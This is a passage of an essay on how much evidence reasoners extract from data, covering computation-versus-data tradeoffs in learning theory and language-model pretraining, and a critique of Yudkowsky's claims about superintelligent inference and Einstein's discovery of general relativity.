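In these experiments, people use 86% of the evidence in a single draw when they are paid for accuracy, about 60% in a rapid series of patterns, and between a fifth and a half in a typical handful of chips. The figure falls to 6% with 60 cards, and it can rise above 100% when the evidence is weak. Because it varies this much across closely related tasks, there is no fixed rate at which people waste evidence that we can simply apply to scientists.

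Scientists also have help that the participants lacked. A scientist with 40 X cards and 20 O cards would write down the numbers and calculate the answer, without wasting any of the evidence. Averaging several people's judgements can also help. If a third of the squared error in people's judgements comes from a bias they all share and the rest from independent random variation, averaging ten people's judgements reduces the squared error to 40% of one person's. Adding more people can't reduce it below a third, because the shared bias remains.

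Participants in these experiments don't have to do the hardest part of a scientist's work on a new problem. The experimenters give them two hypotheses, one of which is certainly true, pick out the relevant observations, and tell them exactly how probable each observation is under both hypotheses.

In Yudkowsky's example, Einstein needed about 27 bits of evidence to make one theory more probable than 100 million others together. Multiplying that by Edwards's factor of two to five gives 54 to 135 bits for a human physicist, but this range applies at most to theories she has already thought of, because Edwards measured how people weigh hypotheses they already have. She can't use any of the evidence to raise her confidence in a theory she hasn't thought of, however carefully she weighs the ones she knows.

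## Why a mind with little computation needs more data

A scientist's evidence may rule out every theory except one that she hasn't thought of. She then has enough data to settle the question, but finding the remaining theory can take more computation than she has. Extra data can make the search easier, even when she could have worked out everything in it from her existing data with enough computation.

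### A hidden rule

Suppose somebody secretly picks 10 of the 1,000 positions in a string of 0s and 1s, then generates random strings and labels each one "odd" or "even" by the number of 1s in those positions. A learner sees the labelled strings and has to work out the positions.

There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 positions out of 1,000, so she needs about 78 bits of evidence to identify the right ones. Any two rules give different answers for half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong rules, which is the most that one binary digit can eliminate on average. After 85 examples, the chance that any wrong rule survives is below 1%.

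An ideal reasoner would know the secret positions at that point. A computer that tests every rule against the examples could take 8 million years to find them, even at a billion rules per second.

With about 1,000 examples, the learner can use algebra instead. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is secret and 0 if it isn't, and so on for the other positions. Each example then gives her an equation. Since only odd and even matter, she uses arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Here is a small case with strings of four digits:

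| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | odd | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | odd | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | odd | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 1110 | even | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

If she adds the first and last equations, s₁ and s₂ cancel and leave s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, the first gives s₁ = 1, and the third gives s₄ = 0. The secret positions are the first and the third.

Solving for 1,000 unknowns in this way takes about 1,000³ = 10^9 steps, or one second at a billion steps per second. Some equations follow from others, so she needs slightly more than 1,000. With 1,010 random examples, she succeeds 99.9% of the time.

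The algebra can't use the fact that there are only ten secret positions, so it needs 1,000 bits of evidence to choose among all 2^1000 possible sets of positions. Using that fact would reduce the evidence needed by 922 bits, to 78. The learner therefore finishes in a second but uses only about 8% of the evidence in her examples.

### Between one second and eight million years

Other methods use fewer examples than algebra and less time than trying every rule. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning of Decision Lists and Parities* (Klivans and Servedio, 2006) describes one that combines algebra with guessing. The learner picks 499 positions at random, assumes that none of them is secret, and solves the equations for the other 501. If she has left out a secret position, the equations will almost certainly contradict one another, and she guesses again. All ten secret positions fall among the 501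 about once in 1,050 attempts, so she has to solve the equations about a thousand times, but she needs only half as many examples as with algebra alone. She can reduce the number of examples further by leaving out more positions, but then she has to guess more often.

Another method, which Klivans and Servedio credit to Daniel Spielman, splits the rule in half. Any ten positions consist of two groups of five, and there are only about 8 trillion such groups. The learner works out whether each group gives "odd" or "even" for every example, then sorts the results to find two groups that together produce the right labels. This method needs hardly more examples than trying every rule, but the computer has to store trillions of entries.

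For the 1,000-digit strings, the methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Examples | Steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every rule | 85 | 3 × 10^23 | 8 million years |
| Match groups of five | 85 | 10^15 | 12 days |
| Leave out 750 positions, solve for 250 | 280 | 2 × 10^13 | 6 hours |
| Leave out 499 positions, solve for 501 | 520 | 10^11 | 2 minutes |
| Solve for all 1,000 | 1,010 | 10^9 | 1 second |

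Mistakes in the labels can make the easy method fail. Suppose one label in ten is wrong. Each label still carries about half a bit of information, so 200 examples are usually enough in principle, and a learner with unlimited time could pick the rule that agrees with the most labels. But she can no longer use algebra, because errors build up as she adds equations. The sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of 20 is wrong 49% of the time. Solving for 1,000 unknowns means adding hundreds of equations, so her answers would be no better than random guesses.

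Collecting more examples doesn't make this method work. Nobody knows a fast way to solve large versions of the noisy problem, however many examples are available, and some encryption schemes rely on the problem being hard.

### What researchers have proved

The table compares the methods people have found so far, and someone may find a better one. To show that fast learners sometimes *must* use more data, researchers have built problems around other tasks they believe are hard.

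In *Computational Sample Complexity*, Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) compare how many examples a learner needs when it has unlimited computation with how many it needs when it must use a fast (tractable) method. They prove that the learner restricted to fast methods can need more examples by a factor as large as any fixed power of the problem's size, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern encryption depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

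*Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (Servedio, 1998) gives a simpler construction. Some examples are useless and always labeled 0. Each useful example contains the whole answer in encrypted form, plus a small unencrypted piece of it. A learner with unlimited computation can break the encryption after seeing one useful example. A fast learner can't, so it has to collect the unencrypted pieces. The unlimited learner needs the same small number of examples however long the strings are, while the fast learner needs a number that grows almost in proportion to their length.

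These problems arise only in mathematics, but similar gaps seem to occur in more ordinary problems. Suppose a patient has a certain disease if she has a fever and a cough, or a rash and sore joints, or a headache and a stiff neck. A researcher who knows only that the rule has three such parts wants to find it from patient records that cover 100 symptoms. Finding a rule of this form that fits the records is NP-hard. According to Decatur and colleagues, the usual fast method searches a larger family of rules that is easier to search, so the number of records it needs grows with 100³, or a million, rather than with 3 × 100. They add that a better fast method might exist.

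Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, claim the first proof that extra data can make up for limited computation in a natural learning problem. The problem is like predicting the results of contests among n players, with at most three in each contest. The learner gives every player a skill score and predicts that the side with the higher total will win. Because of upsets, no set of scores fits every result, so the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best set. A slow method needs a number of results roughly proportional to n. Their fast method needs about n², and they show that no fast method can succeed with only about n if certain logic problems are as hard as they seem.

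Statisticians meet a similar gap in sparse principal component analysis, where they look for a few variables that vary together among many that don't. To find 20 genes that vary together among thousands, an exhaustive search needs a number of patients roughly proportional to 20, while the known fast methods need a number roughly proportional to 20². In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed that fast methods can't do much better, assuming it is hard to find a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network.

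### Why the proofs need assumptions

All these results depend on assumptions that nobody has proved:

| Result | Examples with unlimited time | Examples for a fast learner | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decatur and colleagues | k | k times any fixed power of n | One-way functions exist |
| Servedio | A fixed number | Almost n | Reversible one-way functions exist |
| Daniely and colleagues | About n | More than n, at most about n² | Random logical formulas are hard to refute |
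| Sparse principal components | About k | About k² | Hidden groups are hard to find |
| Blanc and colleagues | A fixed number | About n | Some NP problems take exponential time |

The last row comes from Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), who explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* why proving such a gap currently requires some assumption. If computers could solve every NP problem quickly, then for nearly every kind of rule that researchers study, a fast learner could find a rule that fits the smallest sufficient set of examples. Proving a gap of this kind without assumptions would therefore also prove that some NP problems have no fast solution, which is still a conjecture.

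Blanc and colleagues were the first to base such a gap on the difficulty of NP problems, without assuming that encryption is secure. In their construction, each useful example contains the same logical puzzle and one digit of a coded version of its solution. A learner with unlimited time can solve the puzzle after seeing it once, while a fast learner needs more examples to collect enough digits to recover the solution. If solving such puzzles takes exponential time, multiplying the number of examples by a constant can reduce the learning time from exponential to proportional to n.

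More data doesn't always help. Blanc and colleagues distinguish problems where it does from ones that stay hard however many examples a learner has. Breaking a good encryption system has to be the second kind of problem, or an eavesdropper could do it by listening for long enough.

### What a limited observer can learn from data

The usual theory of information assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't distinguish an answer that somebody could find in a second from one that would take millions of years. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of information for observers with limited time.

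They consider every program P that can calculate the probability of some data X within T steps. To describe the data with the help of a program, one has to write down the program and then specify whatever it fails to predict. The total length in bits is, on average,

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program. They choose the program with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, or how much structure an observer with T steps can extract. The second part of the total is the time-bounded entropy, or how much still looks random to that observer.

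A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little entropy and little epiplexity. A record of coin tosses has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the only thing to learn from it is that it is random. The observer's computing time also matters. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short string of digits (the seed) into a much longer one. Someone with unlimited time could search for the seed and so describe the long string in very few bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good generator looks almost completely random, and has almost no structure, to any observer whose computing time is limited to a fixed power of the string's length.

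They also use the measure to explain how computation can produce something worth learning. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In the usual theory, applying a fixed procedure to data can't add information, yet the rules are short and the trained network takes up megabytes. A limited reasoner can learn a great deal from AlphaZero's games, while an unlimited one would gain nothing from them because it could work out the best moves from the rules.

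Finzi and colleagues tested three equally short rules for changing rows of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. They applied a rule 48 times to each row and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. The networks learned rule 15 quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving as they received more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other two rules.

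The order of the data can matter too. The researchers trained networks on records of chess games, putting either the moves or the final position first. It is straightforward to work out the final position from the moves, but much harder to work out the moves from the final position. With enough computation, the networks extracted more structure when the position came first, but predicted less accurately. With little computation, the order made no difference.

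Epiplexity doesn't fully capture the difficulty of the hidden rule, however. Its definition limits how long a program takes to run but not how long it takes to find. A program with the ten secret positions written into it runs almost instantly, so it counts as available under the definition even to an observer who could never discover it. The experimental estimates are more realistic because they include the time a network spends learning, but they are rough. The simpler of the two estimation methods typically gives a figure several times higher than the other, though the two usually rank datasets in much the same order.

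### Replacing text with computation

Researchers can use language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, to measure how much data extra computation can replace. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but allowed as much computation as was useful.

The results were measured by loss, the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss is better. Training a model on the same text several times reduced its loss on new text at first, but after too many passes the loss rose again because the model was fitting chance patterns in the training text. This also happened with larger models, and one with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did worse than one with 600 million.

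One of the two remedies the researchers found is weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training and so works much like a prior in favour of simpler predictions. When they raised it to as much as 30 times the usual strength, larger models were consistently better. Their best models were trained with 8 or 16 passes through the text.

The other remedy is to use an ensemble, a group of models that are trained separately and whose predictions are averaged. Different models learn different patterns from the same text, so an ensemble can use more of the evidence than any single model in it. Two models with 300 million parameters each can do better than one with 600 million.

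| Method | Estimated best loss | Data that standard training would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Ensembles, unlimited parameters and members | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows are extrapolations to models that nobody could train. Using the best single model that the researchers trained was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much data, and using their best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much. The researchers found similar data savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to continue at larger scales, but the largest models today learn from thousands of times more text.

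Computation is also an inefficient substitute for data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If each of the five models makes 16 passes through the text, training the ensemble takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly ten thousand times as much as one pass with a model of the size usually recommended for so little text.

A small model can keep some of the benefit of a large system. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of this text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. They could also improve on a single model by training a new one of the same size on a mixture of the first model's output and the original text. The generated text contained no new observations, so this is a practical example of computation making information easier to use.

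The largest data saving came from giving an existing model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model given ordinary training on the full 73 billion. Kim and colleagues count this as using 17.5 times less data. Only part of this saving came from extra computation. The ensemble scored ten percentage points higher than a model given ordinary training on the same 4 billion tokens, but nearly four of those points came from adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text.

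### How much data can a bigger model save?

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred language models. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model they trained according to their results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, the second comes from having too few parameters, and the third comes from having too little data.

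In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula to argue that larger models can't make up for a large shortage of data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the result without the steps, but they are short:

1. The computation for training is proportional to N × D. With a fixed amount of it, a model 1% larger must learn from 1% less data.
2. At the best balance, a small change of this kind leaves the loss the same. This happens when 0.34 times the parameter term equals 0.28 times the data term, so the parameter term is 0.82 times the data term.
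3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total loss.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so the model can manage with 1.82^(1/0.28) = 8.5 times less data.

Patel rounds this to about 10. He thinks people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than models do, and concludes that size alone can't explain the difference.

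Newer estimates of the exponents don't change this result much. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the Chinchilla data in 2024 and obtained exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, which reduce the saving to about sevenfold. If the parameter exponent is 0.34, the saving is below e^(1/0.34), or about 19-fold, whatever the data exponent is. A thousandfold saving would require a parameter exponent below 0.145.

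These figures apply to models that divide their computation optimally between size and data. Companies often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the original formula implies that unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 55, still far short of a thousand.

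The formula also describes only one way of training. Kim and colleagues' ensembles did better than a single model of unlimited size could on the same text. Nobody has shown that their 5.17-fold saving in data can be multiplied by the 8.5-fold Chinchilla saving, but even if it could, the total would be only about 44-fold.

A shortage of parameters has a much more dramatic effect. Suppose that a model has the best balance of size and data, and that we want models of other sizes to reach the same loss:

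| Parameters | Data needed | Computation for training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.12× | Unlimited |
| 10× | 0.27× | 2.7× |
| 2× | 0.57× | 1.1× |
| 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 1/2 | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| 1/4 | 12× | 2.9× |
| 1/8 | 800× | 100× |
| Less than about 1/10 | No amount is enough | – |

A model half the size needs about two and a half times as much data to perform as well. One an eighth of the size needs hundreds of times as much, and models slightly smaller than that can't perform as well with any amount of data. Parameters determine both how much a model can store and how much computation it does for each token, so the table doesn't show whether smaller models need more data because they store less or because they compute less.

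### When it pays to collect more

Someone facing the hidden rule has to decide how many examples to collect before she starts calculating. If her computer performs a billion steps per second, the best choice among the five methods depends on how long each example takes to obtain:

| Time to collect one example | Best number of examples | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | 1,010 | Under 2 minutes |
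| 10 seconds | 520 | 1.5 hours |
| 10 minutes | 280 | 2 days |
| 1 day | 85 | 3 months |

The best choice also depends on how fast she can calculate. When each example takes ten minutes, 280 examples are best for the computer in the table. A computer a thousand times slower should collect 520, and one ten thousand times slower should collect 1,010. The slowest one would then use only 8% of the evidence in its examples, but it would finish sooner than if it tried to use more.

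People can often observe an answer more easily than they can calculate it. A cook can tell in a second whether a soup needs salt by tasting it, but predicting the taste from the chemistry of the ingredients would be hopeless. Even for physicists with large computers, observation can be faster than calculation. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions per second, while fully simulating one collision in its detectors takes 1 to 10 seconds (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*). Simulating one second of collisions would therefore take a single processor between 15 months and 13 years.

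The collider cost billions to build, so its collisions are cheap only now that it exists. Physicists also need real collisions to find out whether their current theory is true, because simulations only show what would happen if it were.

A learner can do better still if she can ask for the label of any string she chooses. She tries random strings, each equally likely to be labelled "odd" or "even", until one is labelled "odd". That string must have a 1 in at least one secret position. She splits its roughly 500 ones in half and tests a string containing only the first half. If the label is odd, she keeps that half, and if it is even, she keeps the other. About nine such tests lead her to a single secret position. She then leaves that position out and starts again to look for another.

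Finding all ten positions takes about 110 tests and no algebra, so she could do it with pencil and paper. That is only about 25 more tests than the 85 random examples, and searching rule by rule with those would take millions of years. Decatur and colleagues show that choosing examples doesn't close the gap in data for every problem, and some scientists can't choose at all. An astronomer can't rearrange the planets, so it may be quicker to think harder about the data she already has, as Einstein did.

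## How far thinking can replace observation

An astronomer who thinks harder about old data can learn only what those data contain. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky suggests that a little data may contain a great deal. He imagines a superintelligence that watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he writes, it would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis, though it might still favour Newtonian mechanics. It might guess the theory from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

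### Two readings of the claim

On a weak reading, the superintelligence would have thought of general relativity as one of very many hypotheses. On a strong reading, it would rank general relativity high among them because the frames supported it.

On the weak reading, a mind needs hardly any evidence to formulate the right theory. Mathematicians developed curved geometry before physicists had a use for it, so a mind with enough time could write down Einstein's equations without observing anything. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before the first observation.

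A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued against the strong reading in 2023. He took Yudkowsky to mean that three video frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. He accepts that a superintelligence might invent the equations while playing with mathematics, but he doesn't count that as deducing them.

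He also accepts that it would learn a lot from the first frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near the middle of its image move further than those near the edge, and some disappear round the side. This suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up.

After that, the frames mostly repeat one another. If each new video of the fall gives an independent measurement of the apple's acceleration, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of videos. Going from 20 videos to 2,000 therefore makes the error ten times smaller, which adds log2(10), or about 3.3, bits of precision. A sharper camera may not help either. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on records little more than a toy camera would.

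### Why an apple doesn't reveal gravity

Newton's law says that all masses attract one another, but two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move together. For apples of 0.1 kg that are 0.5 m apart, the attraction is

F = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² = 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons,

and dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10^−11 m/s². titotal's figure for the acceleration is more than ten times too small, apparently because he forgot to divide by the mass. In empty space the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not the five days he gives. In ten seconds each would move 1.3 nanometres. If one pixel covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel, so the mistake doesn't affect his argument.

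A superintelligence that sees no attraction between the apples could explain their fall in many ways other than Newton's. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might have some hidden property like electric charge, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as anything in the picture, with its centre thousands of kilometres away.

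Even a superintelligence that guessed an object was pulling the apple down couldn't work out from its fall how that pull changes with distance. Suppose one law makes gravity weaken with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, another makes it weaken with the cube, and both give the same acceleration at the top of a one-metre fall. At the bottom, their predictions for the apple's position differ by only about 26 nanometres.

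Telling general relativity from Newton's theory is harder still, because the two effects astronomers used to do it don't show up in a video of an apple. One is that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain (titotal gives 38; an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The other is that starlight bends as it passes the Sun.

### The rest of the picture

Some readers replied that titotal had focused too much on the apple's motion, since a photograph also contains information about light. Lenses bend different colours by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes at the edges of objects, and a clever enough mind might reason from these to electromagnetism and then to relativity. titotal answered that a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, which are far too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and that the superintelligence knows nothing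 about the filters used to produce them.

Another reader questioned whether Newton's theory is simpler than general relativity. General relativity takes much more work to calculate with, but its equations are short for anyone who finds curved geometry natural. titotal agreed that general relativity may be the simplest theory for someone who already knows electromagnetism and special relativity, as Einstein did. A mind that has seen only three frames knows neither. Even if the two theories were equally simple, "things accelerate downwards" would be simpler than both and would fit the frames just as well.

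In his original essay, titotal had also revealed that his two example pictures were computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity. Readers objected that somebody must have built the computer, so a picture's existence is evidence about its makers' world. This is true, but the superintelligence would then have even more to work out.

Real photographs raise a similar problem. One reader guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write down, while an image can contain megabytes. But a program that predicts the next frame from the laws of physics must also describe the apple, the planet, the camera, its lens and the way the file stores colours, and another reader pointed out that this description would be far longer than the laws. A program that just moves a red patch down the screen can leave out most of those details.

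Suppose the program with Newton's law is 100 binary digits longer than a cruder one that predicts the frames equally well. Under Solomonoff induction, its odds against the cruder program start at about 1 to 10^30, and the frames don't improve them. So titotal seems right about the strong reading, at least for such a short video. A year of video showing tides, shadows and the Moon could provide enough evidence to overcome those odds.

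### Einstein in his armchair

Einstein is Yudkowsky's main example of someone who learned a great deal from existing data. According to *Einstein’s Speed*, he looked for what the known laws of physics had in common and used it to predict the next one. Nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein thought nobody should be able to detect its acceleration either. All objects fall at the same rate, which makes gravity look like a kind of inertia. He concluded that the Earth follows the nearest thing to a straight line through curved spacetime. Yudkowsky claims that Einstein reasoned like this for years without a mistake that "would have required further experimental evidence to pull him back on track".

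Historians agree that Einstein had few new observations to work with when he developed general relativity. *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020) contrasts the theory with most discoveries in physics, where new results were decisive. Perhaps the most important observation behind general relativity was that all objects fall with the same acceleration, which physicists had known since the seventeenth century.

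However, Einstein also required his theory to conserve energy and momentum and to agree with Newton's where Newton's worked. These requirements came from centuries of observation. Norton argues that they guided him at least as much as his famous principles, several of which turned out to be wrong or empty. For example, Einstein hoped to show that an object's inertia comes entirely from the other matter in the universe, but general relativity doesn't imply this. When his 1912 theory of gravity violated the conservation of momentum, he repaired it by weakening one of his favourite principles.

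### Eighteen arcseconds

The historical record contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that Einstein never needed data to correct him. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations very close to the final ones. Janssen and Renn (2015) explain in *Arch and scaffold* that the two men rejected these equations partly because Einstein misunderstood the role of coordinates. Einstein and Grossmann then published a draft theory with different equations.

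In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested the draft theory of general relativity against Mercury's orbit. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reproduces their notes. At the time, astronomers put the unexplained turning of the orbit at 45 ± 5 arcseconds per century. Einstein got 1,821 and wrote "independently checked" beside it. But he had used a value for the Earth's volume that was ten times too large, which made his value for the Sun's mass ten times too large as well. The formula uses the square of that mass, so his answer was a hundred times too large, and the draft theory actually gave 18 arcseconds.

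The two men looked for other effects that might account for the rest. The effect of the Sun's rotation was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein didn't publish the figure of 18, and he kept the theory for two more years.

*Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) suggests why. Einstein wanted his theory to treat rotation as a kind of gravity, and in 1913 a sign error convinced him that it did. He saw rotation and Mercury as closely related problems, so he may have hoped that further terms would correct the 18. In September 1915 he redid the rotation calculation and found that the theory failed. He immediately suspected that his result for Mercury had the same fault. In November he replaced the equations and got 43, and he listed the 18 among his reasons for giving up the draft.

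The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the Mercury result in a comment on *Einstein’s Speed*, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

If "give or take 5" means one standard deviation of a bell curve, the observations Einstein had set aside favour a theory that predicts 43 over one that predicts 18 by about 2 million to one, or 21 bits. But if he saw a 1% chance that something else was adding to Mercury's motion, by anything up to 100 arcseconds, the evidence falls to about 10 bits. Janssen and Renn think it was perfectly rational to keep the theory, since an error of that size was disappointing but not fatal.

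An ideal reasoner would also have calculated Mercury's orbit using the equations Einstein had rejected. It could have found the right theory in 1913, because the data it needed were already available. The episode is therefore better evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people waste evidence than for his account of Einstein.

The draft theory was also wrong about starlight, predicting that light grazing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct figure. Bad weather and the First World War prevented astronomers from measuring the bending in time to help Einstein.

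### Armchair theories that failed

Later in life, Einstein said that only a purely formal principle could have led him to his equations, and that the experience had made him a "fanatic believer" in logical simplicity. Janssen and Renn call such recollections "highly misleading". *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) likewise concludes that he exaggerated the role of mathematics and understated that of physics.

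Einstein applied the supposed lesson for decades while he looked for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) describes attempts using hidden dimensions and more general kinds of curved geometry, none of which worked. According to *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist* (2020), he always praised his latest equations for their logical simplicity, then dropped them when they didn't produce the particles he wanted.

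As Yudkowsky admits, history mostly remembers the theorists who succeeded. We know about Einstein's failures only because he was already famous. An unknown theorist who spent 35 years on an elegant but wrong theory would have left little record.

Einstein's record doesn't give a success rate for armchair reasoning, because his method before 1915 differed somewhat from the one he used in his later search for a unified field theory. He had more physical facts to guide him in the earlier period.

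### A message with no context

In June 2022 a member of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, posted *Contest: An Alien Message*. It gave readers a computer file with no explanation and two weeks to work out what had produced it. The organiser wanted to know whether minds with limited computation "really stand a chance" at a task that is easy for Solomonoff induction.

The file contained 134,080 binary digits, which encoded 2,095 numbers. The list began with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a short rule generated the rest:

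1. Take the next two unused numbers, a and b.
2. If both are between −2 and 2, add ab + 1, a − b and b − a to the end of the list, and mark a and b as used.
3. Otherwise, add a/2 to the end and mark only a as used.

The first pair is 1.3 and 2.1. Since 2.1 is too large, the rule adds 0.65. The next pair, 2.1 and −0.5, adds 1.05. The pair −0.5 and 0.65 then adds three numbers, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

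Readers solved the puzzle in two days. One of them recognised that each block of 64 digits was a number in the format that most computers use. Others noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones and that many were followed by their own negatives. The winner then wrote a program of about 15 lines that reproduced the file exactly. An ordinary compression program could only shrink the file to 59% of its original size.

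This is a success for human reasoning on unfamiliar data, but the puzzle was easy. The solvers knew that a short program existed and shared a number format with the "aliens". They could also see every step of the process without noise, whereas a scientist usually sees a few measurements from a much larger system. The organiser later agreed that the contest had been too easy.

*Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* presented another file. Its author wanted to show that people find it very hard to discover even fairly simple programs, and expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one". A puzzle-setter could easily make a harder file with a good pseudorandom generator. Its output also comes from a short program, but nobody can find that program in a reasonable time.

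### When the data fit two answers

More computation could in principle solve any of these puzzles, but it can't distinguish between two hypotheses that give the same probability to everything a reasoner has seen. The evidence then multiplies their odds by one (zero bits), so the odds stay at their prior value.

Einstein's principle of equivalence implies that a camera filming a falling apple would record the same frames in a rocket accelerating at 9.8 m/s² as on the ground. A reasoner can still judge that the camera is more likely to be on the ground, but it has to base that judgment on something other than the frames.

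Physicists were in a similar position in 1913. Gunnar Nordström had proposed a simpler theory of gravity than Einstein's draft. Both theories predicted that gravity would redden light, and neither correctly predicted Mercury's orbit. Nordström's theory, unlike Einstein's, predicted that starlight would not bend near the Sun, but nobody had yet managed to check. Weinstein concludes that physicists couldn't use observation to choose between the theories at the time. Einstein preferred his own because he mistakenly thought it explained rotation.

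A reasoner may also discover the structure of some data without learning what they mean. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a method that finds the number and size of a message's dimensions by looking for order in its string of digits. Applied to the 1,679-digit message that the Arecibo telescope sent into space in 1974, such a method should recover the intended grid of 23 columns and 73 rows, but it wouldn't reveal that one of the shapes in the grid represents a person.

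One sceptic in the debate about Yudkowsky's story gave the example of a megabyte of readings from a machine. An analyst might notice that the same four bytes in every record change slowly and use this to compress the file, but she still couldn't tell whether they recorded a temperature or a distance. If the sensor's readings need a conversion table that isn't in the file, she can't work out the table however long she thinks.

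### Noise

Even when two hypotheses make different predictions, random disturbances can hide the difference. According to titotal, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, which is 7 billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples in his example. If the breeze pushed at random, averaging over more videos would reduce the error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of videos. It would therefore take more than 10^19 videos to make the error as small as the attraction.

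Real wind isn't completely random. Two apples side by side change the flow of air, perhaps pushing them slightly together. All the videos would then have the same error, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects using a torsion balance, two balls of about 160 kg each, and an enclosure that kept out the wind. Designing such an experiment takes thought, but someone also has to carry it out.

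### Chaos

A reasoner may know the laws of a system exactly and still be unable to predict it. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting point grow exponentially. If errors double every T days, an initial error e grows to

e × 2^(t/T)

after t days. The forecast is useful until this exceeds the largest error that we can accept. Making e a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by T × log2(1,000), which is about ten doubling times.

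A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. Suppose that the true starting number is 0.3 and someone measures it as 0.301:

| Step | True number | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 |

The prediction is useless by the eighth step, although she knows the rule and makes no arithmetic mistakes. If she measures the starting number a thousand times more accurately, as 0.300001, her prediction lasts until about the eighteenth step. A millionfold improvement extends this to about the twenty-eighth.

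If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by 20 days. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

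Some questions about chaotic systems can be answered. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but past records give a good estimate of how often it rains there. A better reasoner can choose questions that have answers and give accurate probabilities for the rest.

### How much better could a forecaster be?

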